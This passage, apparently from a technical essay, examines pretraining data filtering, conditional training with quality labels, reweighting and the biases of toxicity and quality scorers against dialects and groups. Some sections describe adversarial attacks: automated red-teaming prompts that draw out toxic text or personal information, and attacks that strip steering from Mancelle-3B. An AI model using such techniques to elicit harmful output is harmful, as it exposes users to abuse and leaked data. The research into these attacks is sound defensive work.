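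$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)\; p(x)}{p(\text{good})} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[R(x) \ge t]\; p(x)}{G} = p_F(x)$$

because the text of a document settles its label, so $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is always 1 or 0.

An invented corpus of 1,000 documents contains 700 recipes, 200 heated but harmless arguments, 50 pieces of crude abuse, 10 politely worded threats and 40 testimonies like the survivor's. The scorer flags the crude abuse and, wrongly, the testimonies, but misses the polite threats. Filtering leaves 910 documents, so the filtered model writes recipes 77% of the time, arguments 22% and polite threats 1%, and never writes a testimony. The labelled model, asked for good text, writes in the same proportions.

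For an ideal model, then, labelling does not correct a bad scorer's errors. It has the same false positives and false negatives as filtering and selects equally hard, which matters for Goodhart effects. Reward-weighted regression has a similar form if each document gets a single weight, because a perfect model then reproduces $p(x)$ multiplied by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. Filtering is the special case of document weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

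The equality also holds for prompted text, provided some good document begins with the prompt. If none does, the formula for the next words becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A prompt full of slurs is probably such a case. A filtered model has to continue a kind of text that was absent from its training data, while a labelled model was trained on plenty of it, always after the bad label, and now has to continue it after the good one. The theory doesn't predict which will behave better.

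The usual argument for labelling depends on other differences between real and ideal models. Korbak and colleagues want the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it. When asked for good text, a perfect labelled model would never use anything it had read only under the bad label. A real model uses the same parameters for both labels, so a medical fact from a wrongly flagged page can still help it write good text. It probably also learns to recognise abuse better than a model that has never read any, which matters if someone like the survivor asks it for help.

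The labelled model also learns the distribution of the bad text. In the invented corpus, 5% of the documents are crude abuse, so an ordinary model writes crude abuse 5% of the time. Given the label for bad text, the labelled model writes it 56% of the time, because 50 of the 90 bad documents are abuse. A developer who hosts the model can block that label, but if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it.

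### Korbak's experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each, about the amount that scaling research recommends for that size. The toxicity and personal information experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, and the code style experiments used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

They then had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, except that models that had learned a good label were given it. They graded these texts with the same scorer that had scored the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, about thirteen times lower. The scores of the most toxic texts fell by a similar factor. The averages for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training stopped.

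To measure capability, Korbak and colleagues sampled another 4,096 texts from GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times larger than theirs, and used them to estimate each small model's KL divergence from GPT-3. For code they used Codex, a model related to GPT-3 and trained on programs. They point out that this measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was, so they also tested the models on benchmarks.

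Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both score and KL divergence in any of the three tasks. On the toxicity task, it was the best on both. It also slightly outperformed ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, whereas most other methods lost accuracy. After finetuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it came closest to the performance of the ordinarily pretrained model.

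Filtering ranked first or second by score in every task and beat conditional training on code style. But on personal information and code style, it also moved further from GPT-3 and Codex than any other method. It's hard to say how much of this difference comes from losing the flagged text, because the filtered models also trained on the remaining text more than once to fill the token budget. A developer with hundreds of billions of web pages may not have to repeat any text, so the difference could well be smaller at that scale. Filtering was also the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

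The two regression methods reduced the bad scores only slightly, about as much as their weights would suggest, and lost a good deal of capability. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks. Its LAMBADA accuracy on the toxicity task was very low, perhaps because the training had made so many ordinary words less likely.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether a developer could get the same benefit with less compute by using the scores only later in training. They took models trained in the ordinary way on 50% or 90% of the data and continued training them with the scores on the rest, about 1.66 billion or 330 million tokens. For personal information, conditional training from the start reached an average score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model that switched halfway and 0.0023 for the one that switched for the last tenth. There was also a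 clear gap for toxicity.

This comparison favoured late training in that finetuning usually gets far less than a tenth of the tokens. But it also disadvantaged late training, because the ordinary models had never seen the control tokens. Both their scores and their capability got worse for about the first 100 million tokens after the switch, almost a third of the shorter finetuning run. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because the results weren't competitive with supervised finetuning. So the experiment shows that early labels beat late labels in small models, but not that they beat the post-training developers actually use.

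In their last test, a GPT-3 model that follows instructions acted as an adversary, writing prompts designed to draw out offensive text, personal information or badly formatted code. Each round, the researchers measured how badly the target model responded and showed the adversary some of the most effective prompts as examples for writing 20 more. After ten rounds, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information. On personal information, the adversary needed ten rounds to push the model with early labels to the score that the finetuned model reached after one.

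However, the scores of every method that used feedback kept rising from round to round, with no clear plateau after ten rounds. The figure of 0.0011 therefore describes what the model writes without adversarial prompts and is not a bound on what a persistent user can get out of it. The ranking of the methods also changed, and unlikelihood training performed best on toxicity but worst on personal information.

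### Labels as an aid to learning

Much of the work on larger models since then has instead used labels to make pretraining more efficient, and has measured benchmark accuracy rather than behaviour.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used a label that needs no scorer. They put each page's domain name in front of its text so that the model could tell a Wikipedia article from a forum joke. They left the domain name out of the loss and removed it for the last 10% of training so that the finished model would work without it. This model answered 44.1% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, compared with 28.8% for a model that saw domain names throughout training.

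Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on labelled text, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7% after the same amount and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Training on the top 70% of a larger pool, as ranked by a quality classifier, gave 56.0%. This is a weak comparison of labelling with filtering, because the same classifier had already been used to filter the whole corpus once, which left less for a second pass to remove. The labelled model was no better than the unlabelled one at predicting held-out text, so a study that measured only prediction error would have missed the gain. Gao and colleagues ran most configurations once, though they argue that the variation between runs is small.

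They then replaced the addresses with meaningless codes to find out how the addresses help the model. They conclude that the label mainly serves to group documents from the same source. A label can therefore help a model learn without indicating which text is better.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested labels that express a judgement. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for educational value, and put each page's educational score in front of its text. With scores in steps of a tenth of a point, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average of an ordinary 100-billion-token run. Scores rounded to whole numbers gave no improvement. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that round to 3 or more, so the rounded label had three values, all of them fairly good.

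The 40% saving in tokens came with only a small difference in final accuracy. The model trained with fine scores averaged 47.3%, against 46.7% for ordinary training. Labelling text with its full web address gave 47.7%, and combining the two labels gave no further gain. Fan and colleagues tested their models with an empty label, so the improvement didn't come from asking for high-quality text. The labels presumably helped the model organise its training text.

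Cui, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported larger gains in *Introspective X Training* (2026). A 30-billion-parameter language model graded each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers put either a label from "low" to "high" or the critique in front of the document. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on a general mixture of text, labelling only the mathematics and code. Its average over eight benchmarks was 48.7, against 43.1 without labels. Most of the gain was in mathematics and programming, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

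A second set of runs continued from a model already trained on 95 billion tokens. In these runs, labelling only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data, did about as well on average as labelling everything (53.1 against 53.2, with 46.8 for no labels). Cui and colleagues think that the judge's grades are noisier for ordinary web pages. Labelling everything did far better on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They suspect this is because the training mixture contains GSM8K's own practice questions. Replacing the short labels with critiques raised the average from 53.1 to 55.7.

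In these experiments, the improvement depended on including a label in the prompt. Without one, the model that Cui and colleagues trained on labelled text performed about as well as an ordinary model. This is closer to what Korbak and colleagues intended than to the result of Fan and colleagues, whose models improved with the label left empty.

Their largest model, with 12 billion parameters, didn't learn from labels throughout pretraining. Cui and colleagues took versions that had already read 12 trillion or 18 trillion tokens of ordinary data and continued training them on mathematics or code. The results for the 18-trillion-token version were:

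| Benchmark | Before | After more training without labels | After more training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.1 | 78.3 | 87.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 77.6 | 66.1 | 69.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 59.0 | 59.7 | 70.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 59.6 | 60.0 | 55.3 |

The labels helped a lot on HumanEval. On both mathematics benchmarks, the extra training made the model worse, and the labels only made the decline smaller. On MBPP, the labelled model scored lower than it had before the extra training. The 5.6-point gain when training from scratch is therefore the better evidence that labels help during pretraining, though that model was trained on only about 106 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards.

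Developers can both discard and label text. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model trained on 17.2 trillion tokens using both methods. Six small scorers sorted web pages into five quality tiers, and StepFun discarded the bottom two. It then put a description of each remaining document in front of the text, giving its type, language, subject and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict these descriptions. After that, StepFun left them out of the loss, reasoning that the model already knew how to use them. The descriptions don't include the quality tier, so StepFun used the scores to filter the documents but not to label them.

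StepFun also found that a filter can be too strict when it checked source code against a list of rules for spotting bad files. Keeping only the files that broke no rule removed too much, and the best benchmark results came from keeping files with up to six violations.

None of these four studies trained a model on labels for harm. Their results make labelling more attractive, because developers may be able to label text for safety without giving up capability. But solving more mathematics problems when asked for "high" quality is not evidence that a model is less likely to threaten people.

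### Labels as a way to control behaviour

There is less evidence on safety from larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only part of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a much larger model than theirs. Gao and colleagues also tested their web-address models for toxicity, using the same sampling method and version of Detoxify as Korbak and colleagues. When they started the text with Wikipedia's address, the samples were several times less toxic than those from ordinary training without an address.

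Detoxify was not used to label their training data, so it is a more independent measure here than in Korbak's experiments. But a model that imitates Wikipedia writes encyclopaedia entries, which are rarely rude, so a lower score on unprompted samples is weak evidence of how the same model would answer an angry user. The address can also make a model perform worse. Accuracy on a set of common-sense questions was 60.9% when the text began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

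Labels like these share a weakness, which is that they sit in the same stream of text as everything else. Cui and colleagues write their quality labels as ordinary words, so any user could type them. Even when a label is a special token that users can't type, the rest of the prompt can work against it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why by considering a model that has learned from several kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, without being told which is which. If the two kinds are good and bad text, the probability of the next word $w$ after the words so far, $h$, is

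$$P(w \mid h) = P(\text{good} \mid h)\,P(w \mid \text{good}, h) + P(\text{bad} \mid h)\,P(w \mid \text{bad}, h)$$

The model has to infer from $h$ which kind of text it is in, so whoever writes those words controls the inference. Suppose good and bad text are equally common, and a certain rude opening is ten times as common in bad text as in good. Given that opening, the model should assign a probability of 10/11, or 91%, to being in a bad document, and continue accordingly. If a label tells the model which kind of text to write, it no longer has to infer this, and a perfect model would not treat the rude opening as evidence of bad text. A real model still might, particularly if its training data rarely contained a good label followed by such an opening.

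Castillo and colleagues moved the label out of the text and into a separate encoder in their model, Mancelle-3B. The encoder reads a list of features that the next stretch of text should have. A decoder writes the text and can use the encoder's output, but passes nothing back to it. Words in the prompt therefore can't change how the encoder reads the label.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into many patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Castillo and colleagues used one with 65,536 patterns, discarded those that were rare, constant or hard to interpret, and grouped the rest into 844 units with plain-language descriptions. They then labelled each stretch of 128 tokens with the units active in it and some inactive ones. To make the decoder rely on these labels, they also spliced the training documents so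 that earlier text predicted later text less well.

In normal use, the model predicts the features of the next stretch for itself. An operator who wants to steer it blends in the features of a chosen concept. To test how firmly the steering held, the researchers let an attacker add text to the user's request that was meant to make the concept disappear from the answer. A language model then graded how strongly the concept was still present. The attacks took several forms:

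- A language model proposed up to eight additions for each concept and kept those that worked. Mancelle-3B retained 92% of its original concept score. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model steered by an instruction in its prompt, retained 26%.
- An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 2 of 37 concepts in Mancelle-3B. It broke 21 of 47 in Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model that the researchers had finetuned to follow steering instructions.
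- An attacker who could optimise the model's input numerically, which no ordinary user can do, left Mancelle-3B with 81% of its score. The finetuned Pythia models kept 33% to 42%.

Some of this advantage probably comes from practice rather than from the separate channel. Against the first attack, the finetuned Pythia kept 85%, far more than Qwen and not much less than Mancelle-3B. The gap between Pythia and Mancelle-3B widened under the stronger attacks. A smaller experiment supports the architecture more directly. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version and an ordinary model of almost the same size on the same data. After the attacks, their model's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the ordinary model's were at most 0.83.

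An attacker who could optimise the vectors that Mancelle-3B feeds into its internal layers still removed most of the steering. Attacks that directly changed its internal activity weakened the steering about as much as they weakened steering added to ordinary models after training. Castillo and colleagues also note that an attacker might manipulate the features that the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to the model's internals. Mancelle-3B did slightly worse than Pythia on most of the benchmarks they report, for example 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They attribute this to repeating a small dataset nearly ten times, which they did because labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

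These tests measured whether a requested concept stays in the answer, and none of the labels were preference scores. A developer could presumably use the same method to request text without abuse. If the scorer behind that request confused abuse with testimony, the survivor would face the same error, and explaining her situation in the prompt would be less likely to help.

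## What the scorers miss and what they wrongly remove

To measure mistakes like the one with the survivor's passage, researchers audit a scorer by running it over existing text and comparing its scores with another judgement, usually a person's. For a quality filter, a false positive is a good page with a low score and a false negative is a bad page with a high one.

Counting the text a scorer misses or wrongly removes assumes that somebody knows which text is harmless. If two careful readers disagree about whether a page is harmless, they will also disagree about whether removing it was a mistake. An error rate therefore means little until the auditor says whose judgement it was measured against.

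False positives are much easier to count than false negatives. An auditor can pull a few hundred flagged documents and see how many are harmless. To count false negatives, the auditor has to read text that the scorer passed, where unwanted documents are rare. The filter in the earlier example left 1,000 unwanted documents among 941,500, so the auditor would have to read about 10,000 documents to find ten unwanted ones.

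*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that its safety classifier had predicted to be severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severe and 61% were benign. Typical false positives were domain-registration records, source code, search-engine spam and safety data sheets. The researchers kept the threshold low anyway because they added a reflection to flagged documents instead of deleting them. A false positive therefore only added an unnecessary reflection to a harmless page, while a false negative left a harmful page without one. Deleting the flagged documents would have removed many harmless ones, including safety data sheets.

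Some researchers accept many false positives even when they delete the flagged text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter for removing text about AI that was built to miss as little as possible. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers needed a corpus with almost no discussion of AI to test whether such discussion affects a model's behaviour. Their models did about equally well on capability benchmarks, but the researchers say the filter is probably unsuitable for production training.

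### Mentions of people

Stranisci and colleagues audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are language models that check requests to an assistant and its answers for harmful content. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs (Hatebase) and one of sexual terms (Shutterstock). The other two are classifiers. One was trained on Jigsaw's comments and comes with Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and the other, HateBERT, was trained on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. The researchers collected Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin and measured how often each system flagged sentences about each group.

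| System | Kind | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Shutterstock | word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma classifier | trained filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | trained filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

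The sexual word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender (non-transgender) people, or slightly more. The two trained filters show almost no gap, though HateBERT hardly flagged anything, so a gap was unlikely to appear. The paper concludes that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, which is broader than its figures support. Dolma's classifier does have gaps between other groups, flagging 50.9% of sentences that mention people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5% of those that mention men.

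Some of the difference may be accurate, because pornographic pages also use words for transgender people, and a list of sexual terms is supposed to catch those pages. The same list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. The list's high rate suggests that the sentences came from a narrow set of pages, perhaps sex adverts, since a word list is otherwise unlikely to flag nearly every mention of Central Americans.

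The percentages are also hard to generalise. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated them on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for every group, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so the description and the numbers don't quite match. Either way, the table compares groups within an unusual sample and doesn't show what share of all web sentences about transgender people a filter would remove.

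In the human check, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Both were undergraduate linguistics students, their agreement had a kappa of 0.46, and the sample was weighted towards disputed sentences. The check is good evidence that filters make many mistakes on difficult sentences, but weak evidence about their average error rate.

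An earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), gives a better idea of scale. It identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each sample of Common Crawl pages and counted how many each of seven filters removed. Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed between 0.1% and 4.2%, depending on the filter and the group. They usually removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The sexual word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, and Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Among Western women, these filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, so at least part of the gap comes from what the sentences were about. The study counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database that leaves out nearly everyone.

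Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that toxicity classifiers flag different sentences as toxic. Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, profanity-check (a classifier used to filter the Pile) flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who replaces either of these two classifiers with the other will remove about as much text, but most of the sentences removed will be different.

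### What the filters leave in

Two of the seven filters in that study were quality classifiers, and they removed far more than the others. One, which used OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) as its reference set, removed 45% of the sentences but left 69.3% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful.

A filter that removed 45% of sentences at random would have left about 55% of the harmful ones. This one left 69.3%, so filtering raised the harmful share of the corpus by a factor of about 1.26 (0.693/0.55). The classifier with Wikipedia as its reference set had a smaller effect in the same direction, keeping 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the harmful ones (the paper gives both 90.5% and 93.5%). This fits the earlier finding that books score high on both quality and toxicity.

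However, "harmful" here only means that another filter flagged the sentence, and nobody read the sentences to check. "Slave" and "married to" were among the five terms that matched most often on the slur list, so many of the flagged sentences that survived were probably history or biography that belonged in the data. The result shows that quality scores can't replace toxicity scores, but the 69.3% figure doesn't measure how much harmful text they missed.

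The guardrail audit also ran its three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5% to 4.2%) unsafe. Llama Guard's labels were mostly for intellectual property and privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect. MD-Judge's were mostly for toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which three of the filters do target. If these labels were right, the filters missed thousands of sentences of the kind they were built to detect. But the annotators rejected most of the guardrails' labels on the sentences they read, so the true number could be much lower.

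For an Arabic model, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) tested three quality classifiers against annotated web pages. Two of them identified none of the high-quality pages but still had high accuracy, presumably because nearly all the pages were low quality. Text can also pass a quality filter on style alone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rephrasing a page to sound like Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to get it into the training data.

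### Dialect

African American Language is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and "he at home" needs no "is". *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web pages that a dialect detector had labelled as either African American Language or White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, even though Wikipedia contains very little African American Language.

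The detector, which was built on tweets, often mislabels web text as African American Language. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read C4 texts that it had labelled as the dialect. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the detector had labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those it had labelled with over 90% confidence. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

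The comparison of filters used pages where the detector's confidence was at least 80%, its least reliable range in C4. If the same is true of these web pages, most of the "African American" pages contained no African American Language, and some filters were correctly removing spam. Those pages were also about a third shorter on average, and length alone can change a quality score. Deas and colleagues therefore ran the filters on text whose origin they knew. Eleven of the 16 were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than song lyrics or tweets. But this test only compares kinds of African American Language, so it can't show how the filters treat the dialect compared with mainstream English.

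The word list used to build C4 wrongly removed some African American Language texts and missed others it should have removed. It cut the number of documents that the detector labels as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the corpus as a whole lost about 8%. The annotators still judged 28.9% of the remaining dialect texts inappropriate for a language model to write. Some had got through because the writer had respelled a swear word or replaced its letters with asterisks.

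The evidence on reward models is better controlled. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and translated both prompts and answers into African American Language using hand-written rules for grammar and spelling. All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Given the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. Given "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

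Every model also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. This may partly be because the translations read oddly, as speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of text produced by the spelling rules at only about 3 out of 5. When the researchers used 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, mostly from tweets, six models scored the mainstream version higher and eleven scored the African American version higher, often by tiny margins. Mire and colleagues trust this test less because the pairs have no prompts, and reward models normally score answers to prompts. But it may be the more relevant test for pretraining, since web pages don't come with prompts either. The evidence that reward models would remove the dialect from a web corpus is therefore mixed, but there is stronger evidence that they judge it less accurately.

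The reward models also preferred replies in mainstream English to prompts written in African American Language. Some users may want that, and Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English. But how an assistant should talk is a separate question from whose writing it should learn from, and a reward model trained on assistants' answers gives one score for both.

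### Whose writing counts as good

The audits of named people and identity terms look at whom a text mentions. To find out whose writing a filter removes, researchers need information about the writers. *AboutMe* (2024) uses what people write about themselves on their websites. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) uses school newspapers, because census data describe the schools' locations.

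"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which judges a document by its words and word pairs, from its published description and used it to score 910,000 student newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores.

Each of these effects is small, but together they can add up. A school's average score is about 1 percentage point higher where home values are twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees is 17 points higher. The study estimates that a school in an entirely rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000 would average about 11 or 12 points less than a similar school in an entirely urban county where 60% have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. But all the factors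 together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The share of Black students had no significant effect, perhaps because school papers are mostly written in standard English whoever attends the school.

Subject and style matter more than place. Among opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher. An interview with a departing student got 0.001, and a news story about the footballer Colin Kaepernick got 0.99. The survivor's passage has little chance of a high score, since it is short and nearly every clause contains "I", "me" or "you".

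Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other ways of judging writing:

- Articles from unreliable news sites scored about the same as articles from reliable ones. One claiming that Germany was starving its unvaccinated citizens got 0.93.
- On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The question made much more difference. Essays about advertising averaged 0.74 and essays about travelling in a group 0.05.
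- Poems and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than amateur fan fiction.

The researchers acknowledge that none of these standards is neutral. Literary prizes, for instance, have gone mostly to white men. But a quality score that doesn't track accuracy, examiners' marks or prizes mostly measures how closely a text resembles encyclopaedias and news.

### Political leaning

The same school newspapers provide some evidence of political skew in the scores. Gururangan and colleagues found that articles' quality scores fell by about 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in a county's 2016 Republican vote share. Once they included vote share in the analysis, home values and rural location no longer had a significant effect. The three are correlated, so the study can't separate their effects. The researchers think wealth and geography are more likely than parents' politics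 to explain how students write. The filter may well not penalize conservative opinions as such.

Reward models lean in a similar direction when they score political opinions themselves. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) scored matched left-leaning and right-leaning political statements with three open reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, leaving out explicitly political content, and the left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. This doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because an accurate scorer could rate one statement in a pair higher when the evidence supports it better. But many political statements express values, and it's hard to see how one value could be truer than another in a way that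 a reward model would pick up.

Other scorers can lean the other way. Gururangan and colleagues cite research finding that Perspective's scores match the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who are more inclined to see African American dialects as toxic. Guardrails can flag political content of any kind. All three guardrails audited by Stranisci and colleagues flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive, but none of the four pretraining filters did. One annotator wanted to keep the sentence so that the viewpoint wouldn't be lost. There is less evidence on religion, which Stranisci and colleagues list among the subjects they still have to audit.

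### Who decides what counts as an error

One answer is a fixed, written rule that every judge has to apply. This makes errors well defined, since anyone can check a verdict against the rule, and two developers with the same rule can compare their error rates. A rule can also protect unpopular text. Under a rule that quoting an abuser is not abuse, for example, the survivor's passage stays in the corpus even if it makes the raters uncomfortable.

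But different people write different rules. The three guardrails all follow written categories, yet their verdicts differ. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, whose categories come from similar research, have a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy, and its kappa with the other two is 0.34 and 0.30. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no universal standard of quality exists and that the right one depends on what the model is for.

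The alternative is to ask many annotators, on the grounds that offence depends on the reader and only readers can report it. People also notice different things. Stranisci and colleagues' annotators would have removed 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities and kept 22 because removing them would make sex workers invisible. The paper's two examples are both adverts. The three native speakers who read the African American texts for Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text contained features of the dialect (a kappa of 0.75) but little on whether it was appropriate for a model to write (0.19). They agreed no more than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes. If three people with the same dialect and similar training differ that much, a single rule on appropriateness would overrule some of them without anyone noticing.

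Adding annotators doesn't help if the developer only keeps the majority verdict. Suppose the 12% of people who use an expression recognise it as friendly and the rest find it rude. A single random annotator will keep the text 12% of the time. With three annotators and a majority vote, the chance falls to 4%, and with eleven it is below 0.1%. The larger panel is more reliable, but it removes the text more often. To avoid this, a developer would have to record how each group of annotators voted and why, and then decide how much disagreement is enough to keep a text.

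A fixed rule makes more sense where the harm doesn't depend on the reader, as with a stranger's home address or instructions for making a nerve agent. For offensiveness and quality, separate verdicts from different groups are worth the extra effort, because the developer needs to know where the groups disagree. Either standard is useful to outsiders only if they can see the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers don't release their filtering scripts, and that recent reports tend to describe the filtering only in general terms.

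## How a scorer's errors and bias reach the base model

Wrongly flagging 10% of all harmless text may do a model little harm. If a scorer instead wrongly flags 10% of one community's harmless text and 5% of everyone else's, it makes fewer mistakes overall but changes what the model learns.

An error is *random* if every harmless text has the same chance of it, whatever its subject and whoever wrote it. It is *systematic* if some kinds of text have a higher chance than others. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the scorer flags document $x$. If the developer removes everything flagged, the remaining corpus has the distribution

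$$p_F(x) = \frac{(1 - f(x))\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'} (1 - f(x'))\,p(x')}$$

When $f$ is the same for every document, it cancels and $p_F(x) = p(x)$. The corpus shrinks but keeps its proportions, so a developer who had more text than they could train on loses nothing. When $f$ varies, the proportions shift towards the documents the scorer flags least. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same filter distorts a larger crawl in the same way.

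Random false negatives do more harm, because the model learns from the unwanted text the scorer misses. Experiments with deliberately noisy labels, discussed below, suggest that a small amount of missed text can have a large effect on the model.

### A dialect under filters, labels and weights

Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of a corpus and contains no more abuse than the rest, but the scorer flags 20% of the documents in the dialect and 10% of the others. Removing the flagged documents multiplies the dialect's share of the corpus by about 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, reducing it to 0.089%.

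Developers often run several filters in a row. If five filters had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, the odds would be multiplied by 0.89 five times, and the dialect's share would fall to about 0.056%. Only 33% of the dialect documents would remain, compared with 59% of the others. If all five flagged the same documents, the last four would remove nothing and the share would stay at 0.089%. Real pipelines probably fall between these two cases, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found that toxicity classifiers flag partly different sentences.

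Labelling keeps every document, but a fifth of those in the dialect carry the bad label. Prompting a perfect model for good text is equivalent to filtering, so the model starts a document in the dialect 0.089% of the time, the same as after one filter. When prompted for bad text, it does so 0.2% of the time, twice the dialect's share of the whole corpus. The good label lowers the odds of the dialect only once, when the model starts writing in it. If the text then stays in the dialect, the label has no further effect on which language comes next.

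The good label reduces the dialect further if every sentence has its own label and the writer moves between the dialect and standard English, because each new sentence is then another choice. A writer who would otherwise stay in the dialect 95% of the time would do so about 94.4% of the time under the good label, and these small reductions add up over a long text. Labelling also loses its advantage over repeated filtering if a document has to pass all five scorers to earn the good label. The dialect's share under that label is then 0.056%, the same as after five filters.

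Reweighting also reduces the dialect's share, but by less than filtering. Under the toxicity settings of Korbak and colleagues, a document with a score of 0.9 keeps 41% of its normal weight. If flagged documents keep that much, the dialect's share falls to 0.094%. A smaller $\beta$ would bring it closer to the figure for filtering.

| Use of the score | Dialect's share of what a perfect model writes |
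|---|---|
| None | 0.100% |
| Reweighting | 0.094% |
| One filter | 0.089% |
| One label, good text requested | 0.089% |
| One label, bad text requested | 0.200% |
| Five independent filters | 0.056% |

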